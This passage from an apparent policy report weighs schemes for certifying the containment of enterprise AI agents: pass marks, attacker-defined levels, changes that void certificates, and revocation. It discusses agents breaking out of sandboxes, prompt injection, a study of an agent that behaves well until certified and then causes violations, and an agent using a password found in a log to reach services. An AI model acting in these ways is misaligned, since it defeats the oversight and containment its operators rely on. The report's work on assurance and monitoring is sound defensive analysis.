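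Separate assessments could also miss shared flaws. A bad entry in the platform's list of tools would affect every agent, yet might not appear in any of their individual profiles. Hsu and colleagues therefore propose a baseline profile for the platform that sets an upper limit on what any agent there can do. A single agent exceeding that limit would disprove the profile.

The case for including the agent is that risk depends on the combination of agent and workspace. Agents working together can also do things that none of them could do alone, such as when one retrieves data, another prepares a payment and a third submits it. Hsu and colleagues therefore tie each ordinary profile to one deployment, including the model, harness, tools, credentials and connections between agents.

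Hsu and colleagues propose doing both in layers. An independent assessor examines the platform once, and each agent gets a shorter profile that refers to the platform's. If the platform's profile becomes void, so does every agent's profile. The firm could follow this pattern with one certificate for the workspace and a one-page annex for each agent, listing its model, tools and credentials. Hsu and colleagues allow an agent's profile to rest on documents and settings, without running anything, so the annex must not weaken the workspace tests. Their baseline also covers only containment, so customers would still need other evidence that the agents fix bugs correctly.

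### Fixed pass marks or levels

*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) proposes a certificate with fixed pass marks. An agent that passes at least 95% of its test scenarios is approved, one that passes between 80% and 95% needs a senior person's consent, and one that passes less than 80% cannot be deployed. Buyers can understand these marks at once, and vendors cannot negotiate an easier standard. Assurance levels, such as those of Common Criteria, are easier to misread.

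An average is a poor measure of containment, though. The firm's agents finish about 1,400 tickets a week, so a 5% failure rate would mean 70 failures a week, any of which might be a breakout. The result also depends on what the scenarios cover, because an agent could pass 95% of tests that leave out half the rules. Tuan and Sanyal want the scenarios to cover at least 95% of the applicable regulatory requirements, but the best of the four methods they tested for generating scenarios covered only 48.3%.

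Passing a test with a fixed pass mark also shows less as models improve. A workspace that contained Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 might not have contained Mythos Preview the following April. Tuan and Sanyal partly allow for this by requiring more scenarios and a higher pass mark for agents with more autonomy. But autonomy differs from ability, and an agent with few permissions may still be very good at finding a way out.

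The academic proposals use levels for several different purposes:

| Proposal | What its levels measure | Lowest level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu and colleagues | Who produced the evidence | The institution describes its own agent | An independent assessor tests it |
| Tuan and Sanyal, autonomy | How freely the agent acts | It only makes suggestions | It acts alone and reports afterwards |
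| Tuan and Sanyal, verification | How rigorous the method is | Simulation | Mathematical proof without a limit on length |
| He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* | How much harm one action could do | Advice only | Actions that agents may never take alone, such as deleting audit logs |

None of these scales measures the attacker that a workspace can withstand, which is what a buyer of a workspace certificate most needs to know. The test programme could therefore keep its pass conditions fixed and define levels by the attacker:

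| Workspace level | Attacker | Minimum evidence | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The firm's own agents on ordinary and impossible tasks, with nobody redirecting them | All tests except adaptive attack and instructed breakout attempts; the firm may run them | Internal work without secrets or text from outsiders |
| 2 | The strongest public model, told to escape, and outsiders who adapt | All nine tests, run by an independent assessor | The firm with ten agents |
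| 3 | The same, starting with full control of its virtual machine, with helper agents and several weeks, plus a dishonest administrator | Also a proof or a second independent barrier for each critical boundary, and anchors held outside | Tests of hacking ability, or control of critical systems |

A boundary crossing means failure at every level. The certificate should name the attacking model and the date, for example "level 2 against model X, December 2026". That statement remains true when a stronger model appears, and a buyer can see from the model and date that it has become less useful. Following Hsu and colleagues, the certifier would give level 1 overall to a workspace with level 3 evidence for resisting breakout but only level 1 evidence for protecting records, and would print the separate results beside the overall level.

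### Certifying now or waiting for better measurement

Much of the case for waiting comes from *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025), which argues that a certificate should cover only what current science allows an assessor to know, because otherwise it could create a false sense of security. The paper's example is TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without making any checks. A 2009 study cited in the paper found that sites with TRUSTe's seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it. A weak certificate may attract the firms that most need one to reassure their customers.

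A mathematical result might seem to support waiting too. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, considers an attacker who does nothing until the system has its certificate and then begins. During the assessment, the system behaves exactly like one without an attacker, so no test of its behaviour can tell them apart. If nobody inspects the system afterwards and nobody can revoke the certificate, the attacker can cause at least this many extra harmful events on average:

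H × (v − p) × (1 − γ)

H is the number of tasks after certification, v is the chance of harm per task when the attacker acts, and p is the same chance when the attacker doesn't. The last term, 1 − γ, is the minimum chance that a system without an attacker gets its certificate.

With v at 50%, p at zero and a 95% chance of certification, the firm's 1,400 tickets a week would lead to 1,400 × 0.5 × 0.95 = 665 harmful events a week. The 50% comes from an experiment in which Singh had a simulated banking agent assessed 48 times and gave it four more tasks after each assessment. When the attacker was active after certification, 96 of 192 tasks ended in a violation, compared with none of 191 when the attacker was inactive. The agent used an old model, GPT-4.1 mini, so the firm's rate could be much lower.

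The formula is a reason not to wait. A more demanding test of behaviour could reduce the total only by refusing certificates to more of the honest systems, so better measurement before certification would not solve the problem. Limits that hold whatever the agent does can reduce v, and the power to revoke a certificate can reduce H.

Singh also tested revocation. A monitor counted violations and permanently stopped the agent after too many. The attacker knew this rule and could see the current count. Over 24 planned tasks, average violations fell from 12.00 to 3.81, but the average number of tasks that ran also fell, from 24 to 12.21, so much of the benefit came from doing less work. Violations per completed run still fell, from about 0.50 to 0.31. The monitor raised no false alarms in 48 deployments without an active attack. But it depends on trustworthy reports of what happened, and an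 irreversible leak may occur before it reacts.

An assessor can certify some claims today by checking live network settings, deleting test records and timing a shutdown. These checks would have caught several of the failures in section seven. Results for breakout and prompt injection are less settled, so a certificate should report them as dated measurements against named attackers. This would respect the limit that Chan and colleagues set without leaving firms to run agents for years with no outside examination.

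### Which changes void a certificate

Tuan and Sanyal tie each certificate to exact versions of the agent's code, its model and the formal description of its domain, so any change to them invalidates it. Hsu and colleagues distinguish changes that void a profile, changes that need a partial retest and changes that have no effect. The stricter rule is safer on paper, but a firm that loses its certificate whenever it installs a security patch has a reason to delay the patch. A workable rule for the firm, again a synthesis, might be:

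| Change | Effect on the certificate | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Model: a new one within the certified level of ability | Stays valid during a partial retest | Planted flaws, impossible tasks, a sample of outside attacks |
| Model: a stronger one | Void for that model until retested | Breakout attempts, multi-agent run, adaptive attack |
| Tool: a new one, or new functions in an old one | Void if agents can use it before review | Reachability check, attacks through that tool |
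| Kernel or hypervisor: a security patch | Stays valid; any proof needs checking again | Reachability check, short breakout test |
| Kernel or hypervisor: a missed patch deadline | Suspended | The same, once the firm has installed the patch |
| Policy: a new permission, destination or channel between agents | Void for the requirements it affects | Reachability check, multi-agent run |
| Policy: a permission removed | Stays valid | Check that recording and shutdown still work |
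| New tickets or conversation history | None | None |

Software can detect many of these changes. Zhou proposes that each certificate contain a hash of the agent's complete list of tools, including their versions, code and permissions. Before releasing a credential, a checker recalculates the hash and refuses to release it if the hash has changed. Conversations do not change the hash, so agents can keep working without triggering a refusal. For closed-source tools, the hash covers only the public description, so a supplier could change what the tool does without changing the hash.

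The model is harder to check because it runs at an outside provider. Zhou suggests repeating recorded requests and comparing the answers. By the formula used for zero breakouts, if 300 repeats all match, at most about 1% of calls are likely to differ. But even an unchanged model may answer the same request differently. Zhou found a 5.8-fold difference in consistency among nine models, so the method will work better for some models than others.

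An agent can also gain new abilities during a long task without any update. Ramesh (2026) reports in *When the sandbox won't hold* that Daniel Alabi, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, argues that each new capability should prompt a reassessment of whether the task should continue. If one of the ten agents finds a working password in a log file, the services it can reach may no longer match the certificate. A new graph search could run automatically after every such event, and a human would examine only the results that add a path.

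Hsu and colleagues mention the opposite default, where a profile lapses after a set number of days unless somebody confirms it with new information. The firm could use the automatic checks to renew its six-month certificate weekly in this way. If a check were forgotten, the certificate would then lapse instead of staying in force.

### Suspension and revocation

Chan and colleagues did not settle when to revoke an agent's certificate. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes four grounds: a serious incident, inaccurate or incomplete evidence, a change beyond the approved scope, and new thresholds from a regulator. It also proposes recording each revocation in a tamper-evident public log, so that insurers, regulators and operators all see the same status.

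Suspension allows a quick response before the facts are clear. *Delegation Rights* (2026) would let a platform suspend access for another company's certified agent before a full review if the risk is immediate and severe. In disputed or repairable cases, the agent's operator would get notice, time to fix the problem, a right of appeal and a way to regain certification. The same procedure would suit workspaces. A live route to the internet would justify suspension within minutes, but a disagreement about a requirement's wording would not.

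*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives each agent one of four states: registered, active, suspended or retired. A retired agent loses its authority, but its records remain. Deleting the agent's account to revoke its access could destroy the evidence of why revocation was necessary.

He and Yu describe how such decisions could take effect while agents are working. In their system, an agent can only propose a change, and a separate broker carries it out if the proposal has a signed certificate for that one action. Suspending a class of actions blocks new certificates for it, while revocation cancels certificates the broker has not yet used. Neither can undo a completed action, so the system also re-examines recent decisions to find any that need repair. If the broker cannot get current revocation data, it refuses all high-consequence actions. He and Yu tested a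 prototype on a single workstation with simulated targets, so its behaviour across a large network remains unknown.

An agent may have started other agents. In the legal design of *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), revoking an agent's authority automatically cancels the credentials of every agent below it. Under common law, however, a firm may still be bound by agreements the agent makes with someone who acts in good faith and does not know about the revocation. If the firm stops an agent at 10:00 but its ticket system still shows the agent as authorised, a customer who accepts the agent's refund offer at 10:05 may be able to hold the firm to it. The shutdown procedure should therefore include notifying customers as well as cancelling credentials.
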